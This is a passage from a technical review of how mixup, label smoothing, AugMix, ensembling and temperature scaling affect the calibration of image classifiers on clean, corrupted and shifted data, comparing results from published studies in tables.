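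The factor of $K$ is an upper limit that applies in full only if the network's predictions for the altered versions are independent of one another. If every altered version were identical to the original, the $K$ copies would carry no more information than one image, and the correct weight for each would be $1/K$. Crops and flips of the same photograph fall between these cases, so how much augmentation softens the likelihood depends on how varied the altered images are.

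This complicates the conclusion of Wen and colleagues that augmentation is safe for ensembles as long as it doesn't change the labels. The argument does not directly explain why AugMix raised the ECE of their deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, because the members of a deep ensemble come from ordinary training, which searches for one good set of weights instead of sampling from a posterior. In ordinary training, dividing the likelihood by $K$ only strengthens weight decay relative to the training labels, and without weight decay it would not change the best set of weights. Reduced overfitting in the members remains the simpler explanation for deep ensembles.

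## Experiments that recalibrate the model after training

Most of the ECE figures so far were measured before any recalibration. Anyone with some spare labelled data can then apply temperature scaling with almost no extra computation. By contrast, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *h-calibration* that changes to training require a new network and can reduce accuracy. If temperature scaling will be applied anyway, raw ECE is a poor guide to the choice between mixup and plain training, because it includes errors that scaling would remove. ECE after scaling is more relevant. By that measure, mixup usually loses its advantage, and ensembles do well if their predictions are averaged before scaling.

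### How scaling can reverse a comparison

A single temperature moves all confidences in the same direction, so it can correct some networks completely and others hardly at all. Suppose a two-class task has equal numbers of easy and hard images, and two networks both get 99 per cent of the easy ones and 70 per cent of the hard ones right. The plain network's logit differences are all three times too large, so a temperature of 3 corrects it completely. Soft labels have made the other network underconfident on easy images and overconfident on hard ones, so a temperature that improves its confidence on one group worsens it on the other.

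| Network | Confidence, easy images (%) | Confidence, hard images (%) | Raw ECE (%) | Best temperature | Recalibrated ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 92.7 | 11.9 | 3 | 0 |
| Soft labels | 90 | 80 | 9.5 | 0.92 | 9.6 |

Before temperature scaling, the network trained on soft labels has a lower ECE than the plain network. The plain network's logits are all too large by the same factor, so a temperature of 3 corrects its calibration completely. The soft-label network is underconfident on easy images and overconfident on hard ones, and no single temperature can correct both.

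A more flexible correction could repair the second network by changing every 90 per cent confidence to 99 and every 80 to 70. If training had pushed both groups to 85 per cent, no adjustment of the confidences could separate them again. Statisticians therefore split a proper score into refinement error, which remains after the best possible remapping of a classifier's outputs, and calibration error, which is the rest. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that temperature scaling leaves refinement unchanged in the two-class case. Any fall in log loss therefore comes from lower calibration error.

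Recalibration affects how to choose between models. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) recommends picking the training epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) reports that temperature scaling, ensembling and averaging a network's weights during training can each reverse which model looks better, especially when the data are noisy.

### Mixup and plain training after scaling

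The largest comparison of this kind for mixup comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*. They trained ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four datasets, using plain training and mixup at three mixing strengths. For each network they chose the temperature that gave the best calibration on held-out data. The table averages their results over the four networks. Each cell gives the raw and then the recalibrated ECE in per cent:

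| Dataset | Plain | Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.1 | Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.5 → 0.76 | 2.4 → 1.04 | 9.5 → 1.23 | 13.8 → 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 → 0.73 | 2.5 → 1.08 | 6.5 → 1.08 | 11.3 → 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.8 → 2.51 | 5.2 → 1.67 | 5.6 → 2.41 | 8.9 → 2.61 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.5 → 1.31 | 9.1 → 1.56 | 3.3 → 1.53 | 6.3 → 1.85 |

Before scaling, mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons. After scaling, it had the lower ECE in 7, the higher in 39, and tied in 2. The reversal was clearest on Tiny-ImageNet, where mixup at $\alpha = 0.5$ had less than a sixth of plain training's ECE before scaling and a slightly higher ECE afterward.

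Wang and colleagues report that mixup lost nearly 82 per cent of comparisons after temperature scaling. That figure includes a second set of 48 comparisons, in which they fitted the temperature directly on the test images to find the lowest ECE any temperature could reach. Mixup lost 40 of these, so an unlucky fit on the held-out data doesn't explain the result.

The main exception is weak mixup on CIFAR-100, which at $\alpha = 0.1$ lowered the recalibrated ECE of all four networks and raised their accuracy by 2 points on average. Six of the seven comparisons in which mixup lowered recalibrated ECE were on CIFAR-100, and the seventh was a difference of 0.01 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Depth also seems to matter, since mixup lowered recalibrated ECE in only 2 of 24 comparisons with the two deepest networks, both at $\alpha = 0.1$ on CIFAR-100.

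The harm is consistent but small. After scaling, no mixup network's ECE was more than 1.1 points worse than that of its plain counterpart, and most of the losses were under half a point. Differences in raw ECE often exceeded 10 points. The severe underconfidence of heavy mixup is mostly an error in the overall level of confidence, which scaling with a single parameter can correct. On CIFAR-10, mixup at $\alpha = 1$ had by far the worst raw ECE of the four settings but the second-best ECE after scaling.

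Changes in accuracy can easily matter more than calibration differences of this size. Mixup raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-100 and by about 1 point on CIFAR-10, so someone who plans to use temperature scaling might still choose mixup for those datasets. Accuracy hardly changed on SVHN and fell by about a point on Tiny-ImageNet, so mixup had little benefit on those two datasets once temperature scaling was available.

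A later comparison is less one-sided. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, list results for two ResNets on three datasets, partly taken from earlier work with the same settings. Each cell gives raw and recalibrated ECE in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Plain | Mixup | Label smoothing | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.75 → 0.97 | 2.86 → 1.37 | 3.27 → 1.58 | 3.29 → 0.63 |
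| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 3.61 → 0.92 | 6.87 → 1.18 | 3.35 → 1.51 | 3.33 → 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 13.59 → 2.93 | 8.68 → 2.14 | 6.73 → 4.23 | 10.93 → 2.49 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 12.94 → 2.63 | 8.92 → 3.69 | 7.99 → 4.38 | 11.66 → 2.06 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.18 → 3.18 | 1.92 → 1.92 | 3.21 → 2.51 | 2.64 → 2.10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 3.50 → 3.50 | 2.41 → 1.97 | 3.11 → 2.51 | 2.73 → 2.44 |

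Mixup beat plain training in five of the six rows before scaling and in three afterwards. Two of those three are on Tiny-ImageNet. The plain networks there had a raw ECE of only about 3 per cent, which scaling didn't lower, so they behaved very differently from those of Wang and colleagues.

Label smoothing had the highest calibration error after temperature scaling on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. AugMix, which leaves labels intact, was better calibrated than plain training in all six rows after scaling, although its raw ECE on CIFAR-100 was above 10 per cent. Selecting by raw ECE on that dataset would have favoured label smoothing over AugMix, but label smoothing had about twice the calibration error after scaling.

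### Soft labels as the cause

Wang and colleagues suspected the soft labels and tested four variants of mixup that separate its ingredients:

- Shrinkage only moves every image and label part of the way towards the dataset average, as in the analysis by Carratino and colleagues, without the noise that random partners add.
- Labels only keeps each original image but mixes its label with that of a random partner.
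- Same class blends two images of one class, so the label needs no mixing.
- Inputs only blends images of any classes but keeps the label of just one of them.

The table shows the average difference across networks, in percentage points, between each variant's recalibrated ECE and that of plain training. The Tiny-ImageNet averages include two pretrained networks.

| Training | Labels | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
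|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage only | Soft | +0.55 | +0.91 | +2.24 | +1.26 |
| Labels only | Soft | +0.55 | +0.78 | +1.56 | +1.14 |
| Same class | One-class | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.69 | +0.13 |
| Inputs only | One-class | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.27 |
| Full mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | Soft | +0.36 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.51 |

Both soft-label variants raised recalibrated ECE on all four datasets, while both variants with one-class labels lowered it on three of them. This is good evidence that the soft labels cause the increase. Wang and colleagues explain that soft labels hold confidence down during training, which leaves less for temperature scaling to improve. The earlier example suggests this could happen because the amount of softening doesn't depend on how hard an image is, so training pushes easy and hard images towards the same moderate confidence.

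Their explanation doesn't cover why full mixup did less harm than either soft-label variant. On CIFAR-100, full mixup raised recalibrated ECE by 0.10 points, while mixing only the labels raised it by 1.56, so blending the images must undo much of the damage. A plausible reason is that a mixed label is correct for a mixed image, so the network can learn to have low confidence on blended images and high confidence on clean ones. When only the labels are mixed, the same clean image appears with a different second class each time, and the network has to become less confident on clean images.

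The inputs-only variant also helps explain the 2019 experiment in which Thulasidasan and colleagues gave blended images one-class labels. They saw no real calibration benefit, but they measured ECE before any recalibration. Networks trained this way can stay overconfident and still be easy to correct with temperature scaling.

One-class labels reduce accuracy, however. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same-class and inputs-only variants were 3 to 4 points less accurate than plain training. On CIFAR-100, the inputs-only variant gained 0.2 points, while full mixup gained 3.6. Wang and colleagues later designed a training method meant to reach mixup's accuracy while fitting one-class labels.

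### A theorem about overlapping classes

Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that for some data no temperature can calibrate a network that has memorized its training labels, whereas a form of mixup can keep the calibration error bounded.

In the simplest example, each input is a single number and the classes come in pairs. The first class in a pair is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The second covers an interval of the same length that starts a little later, so the two overlap, and the next pair lies far away. An input in the overlap is equally likely to belong to either class, so the correct predicted probability is one half for each. A network that has memorized its training data assigns almost all the probability to the class of the nearest training example.

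Raising the temperature lowers that certainty, but the freed probability goes to all the other classes about equally, including distant ones. Suppose 100 classes form 50 pairs, and the two classes in each pair overlap completely. The best temperature then gives the favoured class 50 per cent and spreads the other 50 per cent over the remaining 99 classes, so the one real alternative gets about 0.5 per cent when it should get 50.

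The general theorem makes three assumptions about the network. On every training example, the logit of the labelled class exceeds all the others by a wide margin. The logits of the other classes are roughly equal. And the labelled class's logit barely changes close to the training examples. Let $\omega$ be the share of each class that overlaps with another and $k$ the number of classes. Even a temperature chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities then leaves an expected error of at least the order of

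$$\left(\omega - \frac{1}{k}\right)\log k$$

The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss a classifier has over one that outputs the true probabilities. Assigning every class equal probability also has an error of order $\log k$, so Chidambaram and Ge describe the scaled network as asymptotically no better than random. The constants still matter in practice. In the 100-class example, the error is 2.3 with the best temperature and 3.9 with uniform guessing.

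Mixup avoids the problem because a point in the overlap lies between training examples of both classes. Blends that land there carry both labels, so the network learns to give both classes a substantial probability. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the error then stays below a constant, regardless of the number of classes or how much they overlap. But the proof requires blending $d+1$ nearby examples when each input consists of $d$ numbers, which is impractical for photographs. They conjecture that blending pairs is enough for real networks.

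The theorem and the results of Wang and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. In the 100-class example, the best temperature gives the network 50 per cent confidence, and half its predictions are right, so its ECE is zero. The remaining error is entirely in the probabilities of the other classes, which ECE ignores. The assumption of roughly equal logits is also strong. A real network that confuses wolves with huskies will often give "husky" the second-highest logit for a wolf, and scaling would then mainly raise the probability of the right alternative.

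### Experiments with noisy labels

To test the theory on images, Chidambaram and Ge created overlaps artificially. They paired each class with another and switched a quarter or half of its training labels to the partner class. They then compared temperature-scaled plain training with unscaled mixup, using ResNeXt-50 networks and five runs per setting. The last column gives the log loss of a classifier that assigns every class the same probability:

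| Dataset | Switched labels (%) | Log loss, plain, scaled | Log loss, mixup | ECE, plain, scaled (%) | ECE, mixup (%) | Log loss of an even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 22.6 | 7.1 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5.95 | 1.77 | 55.4 | 17.6 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 5.50 | 2.46 | 43.7 | 8.1 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 8.02 | 3.54 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | 0 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 7.0 | 9.2 | 2.30 |
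| SVHN | 50 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 48.0 | 13.1 | 2.30 |

Mixup looks far better almost everywhere, and its lead in log loss widens as the noise increases, but the last column gives reason to doubt the comparison. A very high temperature gives all classes nearly equal predicted probabilities, so a well-fitted temperature should never leave the log loss much above that of an even guess. In four of the six rows, including CIFAR-100 with no switched labels, the scaled plain networks have a log loss well above that level.

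The size of the improvement is also suspicious. Scaling lowered the log loss of the plain networks by about 9 per cent in all nine settings that Chidambaram and Ge tested. When nearly all of a network's loss comes from extremely confident mistakes, log loss is roughly proportional to $1/T$, so a uniform 9 per cent drop suggests a temperature of about 1.1. Networks with an ECE of 50 per cent need a much higher temperature. The fitting procedure probably stopped far from the best value, in which case these experiments don't show that temperature scaling fails.

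The same doubt applies to their artificial data, which consist of two overlapping clusters in 300 dimensions. At the greatest overlap, the plainly trained model had a log loss of 4.30 after scaling, compared with 0.82 for ordinary mixup and 0.74 for a version of mixup that blends five points. Predicting 50 per cent every time would have given a log loss of 0.69, which is better than all three.

The training recipe also favoured mixup. The plain networks had no augmentation or weight decay and were trained until they memorized the data, because the theory is about memorization. Before scaling, their ECE on unaltered CIFAR-10 was 23 per cent, against less than 4 per cent for the plain ResNets of Wang and colleagues. Chidambaram and Ge attribute the small effect of scaling to this lack of regularization.

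Leaving mixup unscaled made little difference, since scaling barely changed the mixup networks in their appendix. If the same fitting problem affected that result, however, it is weak evidence of how well mixup networks can be recalibrated. Log loss also rewards accuracy, and they acknowledge that mixup's lower error explains part of its lead on the two CIFAR datasets. On SVHN, plain training was more accurate than mixup but still had worse log loss.

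For networks trained in the usual way, the comparison by Wang and colleagues is the better guide. The theorem is still a reason for caution on tasks with many ambiguous inputs, especially when all the class probabilities are used and not just the confidence. Neither study tested noisy labels together with ordinary regularization and a well-fitted temperature, so it is still unclear how much mixup helps on such data.

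### Averaging first and scaling afterwards

With an ensemble, the order of the steps matters more than the choice of training method. Rahaman and Thiery compared four procedures:

- (A) Average the members' predictions and leave them unscaled.
- (B) Fit a separate temperature for each member, then average.
- (C) Apply one shared temperature to all members before averaging, and choose it so that the average has the lowest log loss.
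- (D) Average first, then fit a temperature to the average. They call this pool-then-calibrate.

An averaged prediction has no logits of its own, so procedure D uses the logarithms of the averaged probabilities $\bar p_k$ in their place. This amounts to raising each probability to a power and rescaling so that they add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\bar p_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,1/T}}$$

The order of averaging and temperature scaling matters a great deal. On the full CIFAR-100 training set, scaling each member and then averaging gave an ECE of 13.2 per cent, while averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave 3.4 per cent. The latter ensemble also had the best log loss (0.770) and the best Brier score (0.303), with the same accuracy.

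They also tested all four procedures on five small training sets with 30 mixup networks each, repeating the fit with 50 different held-out sets. B did worse than C and D on most measures, and A was not competitive. C and D performed about equally well. Replacing the mean with a median, or dropping outlying predictions before averaging, did not consistently improve the results.

Procedure C works because the shared temperature that calibrates the average leaves each member slightly overconfident on its own, and averaging then removes the excess. Procedure D has the advantage that it can't change the ensemble's predicted class, whereas scaling before averaging can.

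The example of three independent classifiers, each right 80 per cent of the time, shows what the temperature does. Their average was underconfident by 19.2 points. A temperature of 1/3 cubes the averaged probabilities before rescaling them:

| Members' predictions | Confidence before (%) | Confidence after (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 80 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Two against one | 60 | 77.1 | 80 |

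ECE falls from 19.2 to 1.4 per cent. The first row matches exactly because cubing the averaged odds of 4 to 1 gives 64 to 1, the same odds that three independent pieces of evidence give when combined. The second row stays slightly too low because no single temperature fits both cases.

The best temperature $T$ depends on how often the members fail together, so it has to be estimated on held-out data rather than set to one over the number of members. For the three classifiers, the temperature with the lowest log loss is 0.31 if their errors are independent and about 0.86 if they share most of their errors, as in the earlier variation of the example. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the average was below 1, which means the averages were underconfident.

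Wu and Gales also compared scaling before and after averaging on CIFAR-100. In the "before" version each member had its own temperature, apparently chosen to suit the ensemble as a whole. They also tried a third version that applies six different temperatures to the average, one for each range of confidence. ECE in per cent was:

| Ensemble | Unscaled | Scaled before averaging | Scaled after averaging | Six temperatures after averaging |
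|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11.55 | 3.24 | 2.19 | 2.33 |
| DenseNet-100 | 2.54 | 2.08 | 1.83 | 1.31 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 3.22 | 1.88 | 1.82 | 1.20 |

Scaling after averaging was at least as good in every row, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Extra temperatures helped two of the four ensembles. The DenseNet-121 ensemble was already well calibrated before scaling, and no version of scaling improved its calibration.

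Wu and Gales chose their temperatures to minimize ECE, which improved the DenseNet-100 ensemble's ECE but raised its log loss from 0.670 to 0.685. Fitting to log loss, as Rahaman and Thiery do, avoids improving ECE in a way that makes the probabilities worse.

Each new round of averaging makes rescaling necessary again. Wu and Gales calibrated an ensemble of each architecture separately and then took a weighted average of the four ensembles. The result was again slightly underconfident, with an ECE of 2.2 per cent, and rescaling it with one more temperature lowered the ECE to 1.2 per cent.

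More recent results suggest smaller gains. In their tuning experiments, Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared procedures B and C for ensembles of four or eight networks. On CIFAR-10, scaling each member improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's, as theory predicts. The shared temperature improved ECE on three of their four tasks, often only modestly, and could worsen it on the graph task. Procedure D performed about as well as C. Temperature scaling added no significant benefit once they had chosen the stopping time for the ensemble as a whole, so this kind of early stopping may provide much of the same benefit.

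Mixup's effect on a scaled ensemble is less clear than its effect on a single network. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, applied pool-then-calibrate, and reported a clear benefit from adding mixup. Wang and colleagues found that mixup made most single networks slightly worse after scaling, but they used full training sets and judged the networks by ECE. A network trained on only 1,000 images overfits badly, so a method that reduces overfitting can improve accuracy and log loss enough to outweigh a small loss in calibration.

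### The held-out data

All of these corrections require labelled examples that no member has trained on. Rahaman and Thiery tried fitting the temperature on the training images, including mixed and otherwise altered versions, and couldn't get satisfactory results. That is unsurprising, because a network that has learned its training labels makes too few mistakes on them for its overconfidence to be measured.

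The members of an ensemble also have to share held-out examples. In cross-validation, each member holds out a different part of the data and the other members train on that part, so no examples are left for testing the whole ensemble fairly. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose a compromise in which neighbouring members share half of their held-out sets, so that one can at least evaluate pairs of members.

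The held-out examples should also resemble the inputs the system will receive in use, since a temperature that fits ordinary photographs can be wrong for blurred ones.

Recalibration can require little data. Rahaman and Thiery used 50 images for three of their small datasets, 300 for CIFAR-100 and 500 for a set of eye scans. Wu and Gales used 5,000. Fredsgaard and Schmidt usually got the best results by holding out 1 to 5 per cent of the data, because a larger share left too little data for training and a smaller one made the temperature unstable.

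A held-out set of 50 images works only if the classifier makes a fair number of mistakes, as networks trained on about a thousand images do. An ensemble with 96 per cent accuracy would make two mistakes on 50 images on average, and would have about a 13 per cent chance of making none, in which case the fit breaks down. A more accurate ensemble therefore needs a larger held-out set.

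## Tests on corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

Deployed systems receive blurred, noisy and badly lit images as well as clean ones. Researchers simulate this with CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, which are corrupted copies of standard test sets. They contain 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five intensities. Researchers keep these corruptions out of the training data. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) cite a rise in error from 22 per cent on ImageNet to 64 per cent on ImageNet-C for classifiers of the time.

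A foggy picture of a cat still has a correct label, so researchers can compute accuracy and ECE as usual. But if a network trained on ten classes receives an image from an eleventh, every label it can predict is wrong, so there is no accuracy to compare with its confidence. Tests on unknown classes instead measure whether confidence is lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

### Ensembles and temperature scaling under corruption

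The first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data came from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, without mixup, and tested them on 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. Their ensembles had ten members. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over all the corrupted test sets, in per cent:

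| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| MC-dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling did well on CIFAR-10 where the corruption did little damage, but its upper-quartile calibration error was far worse than the ensemble's. A temperature fitted on clean images corrects only the overconfidence on those images. Ensemble members tend to disagree more on harder images, so averaging their predictions lowers confidence more where accuracy is lower. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve calibration under medium or strong corruption, which suggests that the ensemble's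 advantage doesn't come from its size alone. An ensemble of five networks achieved most of the gain.

The ensemble's advantage did not extend to every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues tested models that predicted clicks on advertisements, replacing some of the categorical inputs with random values. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its median ECE was 10.0 per cent, against 9.7 per cent for the plain network. Temperature scaling raised ECE to 11.3 per cent.

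Ensembles that need less compute may also help less. Cooper Stickland and Murray found that a BatchEnsemble had an ECE of 13.2 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, against 13.5 per cent for a single network, and that both had an ECE of 19.9 per cent on CIFAR-100-C. The members of a BatchEnsemble share most of their weights, so their predictions probably differ too little to lower confidence much.

### AugMix and mixup on single networks

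The paper that introduced AugMix also tested mixup on corrupted images. Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration with a relative of ECE that squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the root, so large gaps count for more. These are averages over four networks on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted | Wrong answers, corrupted |
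|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.7 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| CutMix | 4.2 | 19.6 | 30.3 |
| Mixup | 13.9 | 11.4 | 23.5 |
| AugMix | 3.6 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

Mixup more than doubled the calibration error on clean images but halved it on corrupted ones. The mixup networks were better calibrated on corrupted images than on clean ones, which would be odd if they had simply learned to estimate how likely their predictions were to be correct.

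AugMix did better on both kinds of image, probably for a different reason. It more than halved the number of wrong answers on corrupted images, so there was less overconfidence to remove. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes to contrast and brightness, so the networks were not trained on the corruptions used to test them. On ImageNet-C, combining AugMix with an ensemble kept calibration error roughly steady as the corruption got stronger, although the number of wrong answers rose.

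### The reversal for mixup ensembles

Wen and colleagues found the same reversal in ensembles. Mixup had made their ensembles badly underconfident on clean CIFAR images, but it lowered ECE on corrupted ones. The figures are averages over all corruptions and intensities, in per cent:

| Ensemble | Training | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
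| BatchEnsemble | Plain | 77.5 | 12.9 | 54.1 | 19.1 |
| BatchEnsemble | Mixup | 80.0 | 9.3 | 59.3 | 8.8 |
| BatchEnsemble | AugMix | 89.5 | 2.6 | 67.1 | 7.1 |
| BatchEnsemble | AugMix and mixup | 90.1 | 2.8 | 69.3 | 4.8 |
| Deep ensemble | Plain | 76.8 | 9.8 | 54.1 | 13.8 |
| Deep ensemble | Mixup | 83.3 | 8.0 | 61.0 | 8.9 |
| Deep ensemble | AugMix | 89.5 | 3.3 | 68.2 | 6.7 |
| Deep ensemble | AugMix and mixup | 90.0 | 4.3 | 69.3 | 7.6 |

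Mixup cut BatchEnsemble's ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 19.1 to 8.8 per cent. Part of this drop comes from better accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence stays the same. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points, which could account for about half of the 10.3-point drop, and lower confidence would have to account for the rest.

### Two errors that cancel

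Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal to models becoming more overconfident as images are more heavily corrupted. Corruption usually lowers accuracy faster than it lowers confidence, which pushes a model towards overconfidence. Heavy mixup pushes it towards underconfidence, so the two errors partly cancel on corrupted images.

Suppose that a plain ensemble is calibrated on clean images, and that mixup lowers confidence by 8 points on every kind of image without changing accuracy:

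| Test images | Accuracy (%) | Plain confidence (%) | Plain gap (points) | Mixup confidence (%) | Mixup gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 96 | 0 | 88 | +8 |
| Mild corruption | 92 | 94 | −2 | 86 | +6 |
| Medium corruption | 80 | 88 | −8 | 80 | 0 |
| Severe corruption | 55 | 75 | −20 | 67 | −12 |

The mixup ensemble is closer to calibrated whenever corruption makes the plain ensemble overconfident by more than 4 points. Under medium corruption, it has no gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because the overconfidence caused by corruption happens to equal the 8 points by which mixup lowers confidence. Training does not match that reduction to how badly the images will be corrupted.

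Averaging over all inputs can hide miscalibration. If 60 per cent of the inputs are clean and 40 per cent severely corrupted, the mixup ensemble's overall gap is exactly zero, although it is underconfident on the clean inputs and overconfident on the corrupted ones. A system that refers low-confidence cases to a person would refer too many clean images and too few corrupted ones.

How well mixup offsets overconfidence on corrupted images also depends on how well the network withstands the corruption. AugMix ensembles stay fairly accurate on these images, so they have less overconfidence to offset. Adding mixup to AugMix deep ensembles improved accuracy but raised ECE from 3.3 to 4.3 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and from 6.7 to 7.6 per cent on CIFAR-100-C. Adding it to AugMix with BatchEnsemble made little difference to calibration on CIFAR-10-C and improved it on CIFAR-100-C.

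A clearer failure comes from Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They trained single 18-layer ResNets with ordinary mixup and with NoisyMix, which adds noise and also mixes the network's internal representations of images. ECE in per cent was:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.3 | 17.6 |
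| Mixup | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| NoisyMix | 20.2 | 20.8 |

Ordinary mixup was worse calibrated than plain training on clean images but better on corrupted ones, whereas NoisyMix was worse on both. NoisyMix's error rate on clean images was only 4.4 per cent, so at least 15.8 of its 20.2 points of ECE there must be underconfidence. NoisyMix also makes networks unusually robust, with 72 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100-C against 49 per cent for plain training. If corruption hardly lowers accuracy, the underconfidence from training remains.

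Even ordinary mixup may leave networks underconfident on many corrupted images. Hu and colleagues added a penalty that discourages the loss from changing sharply when the input changes slightly. Adding it to mixup lowered ECE from 14.0 to 7.5 per cent on clean images and from 12.4 to 7.3 per cent on corrupted ones. Most of the original error on clean images was underconfidence, so much of the improvement there must have come from higher confidence. If the penalty also raised confidence on corrupted images, the mixup network must have been underconfident on many of those too. Raising confidence can also worsen calibration, as the test-time rescaling by Carratino and colleagues did for mixup networks on ImageNet-C.

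By the same reasoning, stochastic depth more likely made BatchEnsembles overconfident than underconfident. It had raised a BatchEnsemble's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images, and Cooper Stickland and Murray found that it also raised ECE on CIFAR-100-C, from 19.9 to at least 24.7 per cent. Underconfidence would probably have offset some of the overconfidence caused by corruption.

### A test in which averaging did harm

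Rahaman and Thiery reported a result that seems to contradict the reversal. They trained 30 networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a mixing strength of 1 and tested them on images with Gaussian noise:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 59.4 | 6.57 | 1.237 | 0.549 |
| Their average | 64.6 | 15.13 | 1.145 | 0.511 |
| Average, then temperature scaling | 64.6 | 1.65 | 1.059 | 0.480 |

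Averaging more than doubled ECE, and much of the new error must be underconfidence. The members' mean confidence could not exceed their accuracy plus their ECE, or 66.0 per cent, and averaging cannot raise it. The ensemble's accuracy was 64.6 per cent, so it could be overconfident by at most 1.3 points overall. At least 6.9 of its 15.1 points of ECE therefore come from underconfidence.

Wen and colleagues compared ensembles with and without mixup, whereas Rahaman and Thiery compared individual mixup networks with the average of those networks' predictions. Both results can be true, because averaging may worsen the calibration of mixup networks and still produce an ensemble that is better calibrated than a plain one. Rahaman and Thiery did not include a plain ensemble in this test.

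Other differences probably made their ensemble less confident. Networks trained on only 1,000 images are likely to disagree often, and an average over 30 of them reflects more of that disagreement than an average over four. Their test also used a single type of corruption, of unstated strength, while Wen and colleagues averaged over 15 types at all five intensities. If the noise was mild, it would have added little overconfidence to offset the ensemble's underconfidence. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

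The low ECE after scaling is encouraging, but it is a single result on one type of corruption. Rahaman and Thiery apparently fitted the temperature, which raised the average's confidence, on clean held-out images. The same temperature works on noisy images only if the noise lowers confidence about as much as accuracy. When Wen and colleagues added temperature scaling to a modified form of mixup, ECE improved on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

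### Distance from the training images

Uncorrupted inputs can also be unfamiliar. Rahaman and Thiery sorted the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images by their distance from a training set of 1,000 images. They turned each image into a list of 128 numbers with SimCLR, a method that learns to represent images without using labels, because comparing pixels would capture little about content. A test image's distance was the distance between its list and that of the nearest training image.

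On test inputs further from the training set, the ensembles made more mistakes and their predictions had higher entropy. But entropy did not rise enough to match the extra mistakes, and accuracy minus confidence fell with distance at every mixing strength. The problem seen with corrupted images therefore also occurs, in a milder form, within an ordinary test set.

More mixup generally made the ensembles more accurate and less overconfident, but a mixing strength of 0.2 was enough to produce most of the change. Temperature scaling each member before averaging almost eliminated the differences between mixing strengths, so for these small training sets, temperature scaling could largely reproduce mixup's effect on confidence.

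### Shifts that occur in practice

Artificial corruptions may poorly represent the changes a deployed system faces. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different staining and photographs from new locations. They tested label smoothing and the entropy penalty, but not mixup.

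Combining the two methods gave the lowest ECE before recalibration on seven of the eight tasks. In ensembles, the combination improved calibration on shifted data for every task but often worsened it on unshifted data, much as mixup had done on the CIFAR sets. After recalibration, no training method consistently beat plain training.

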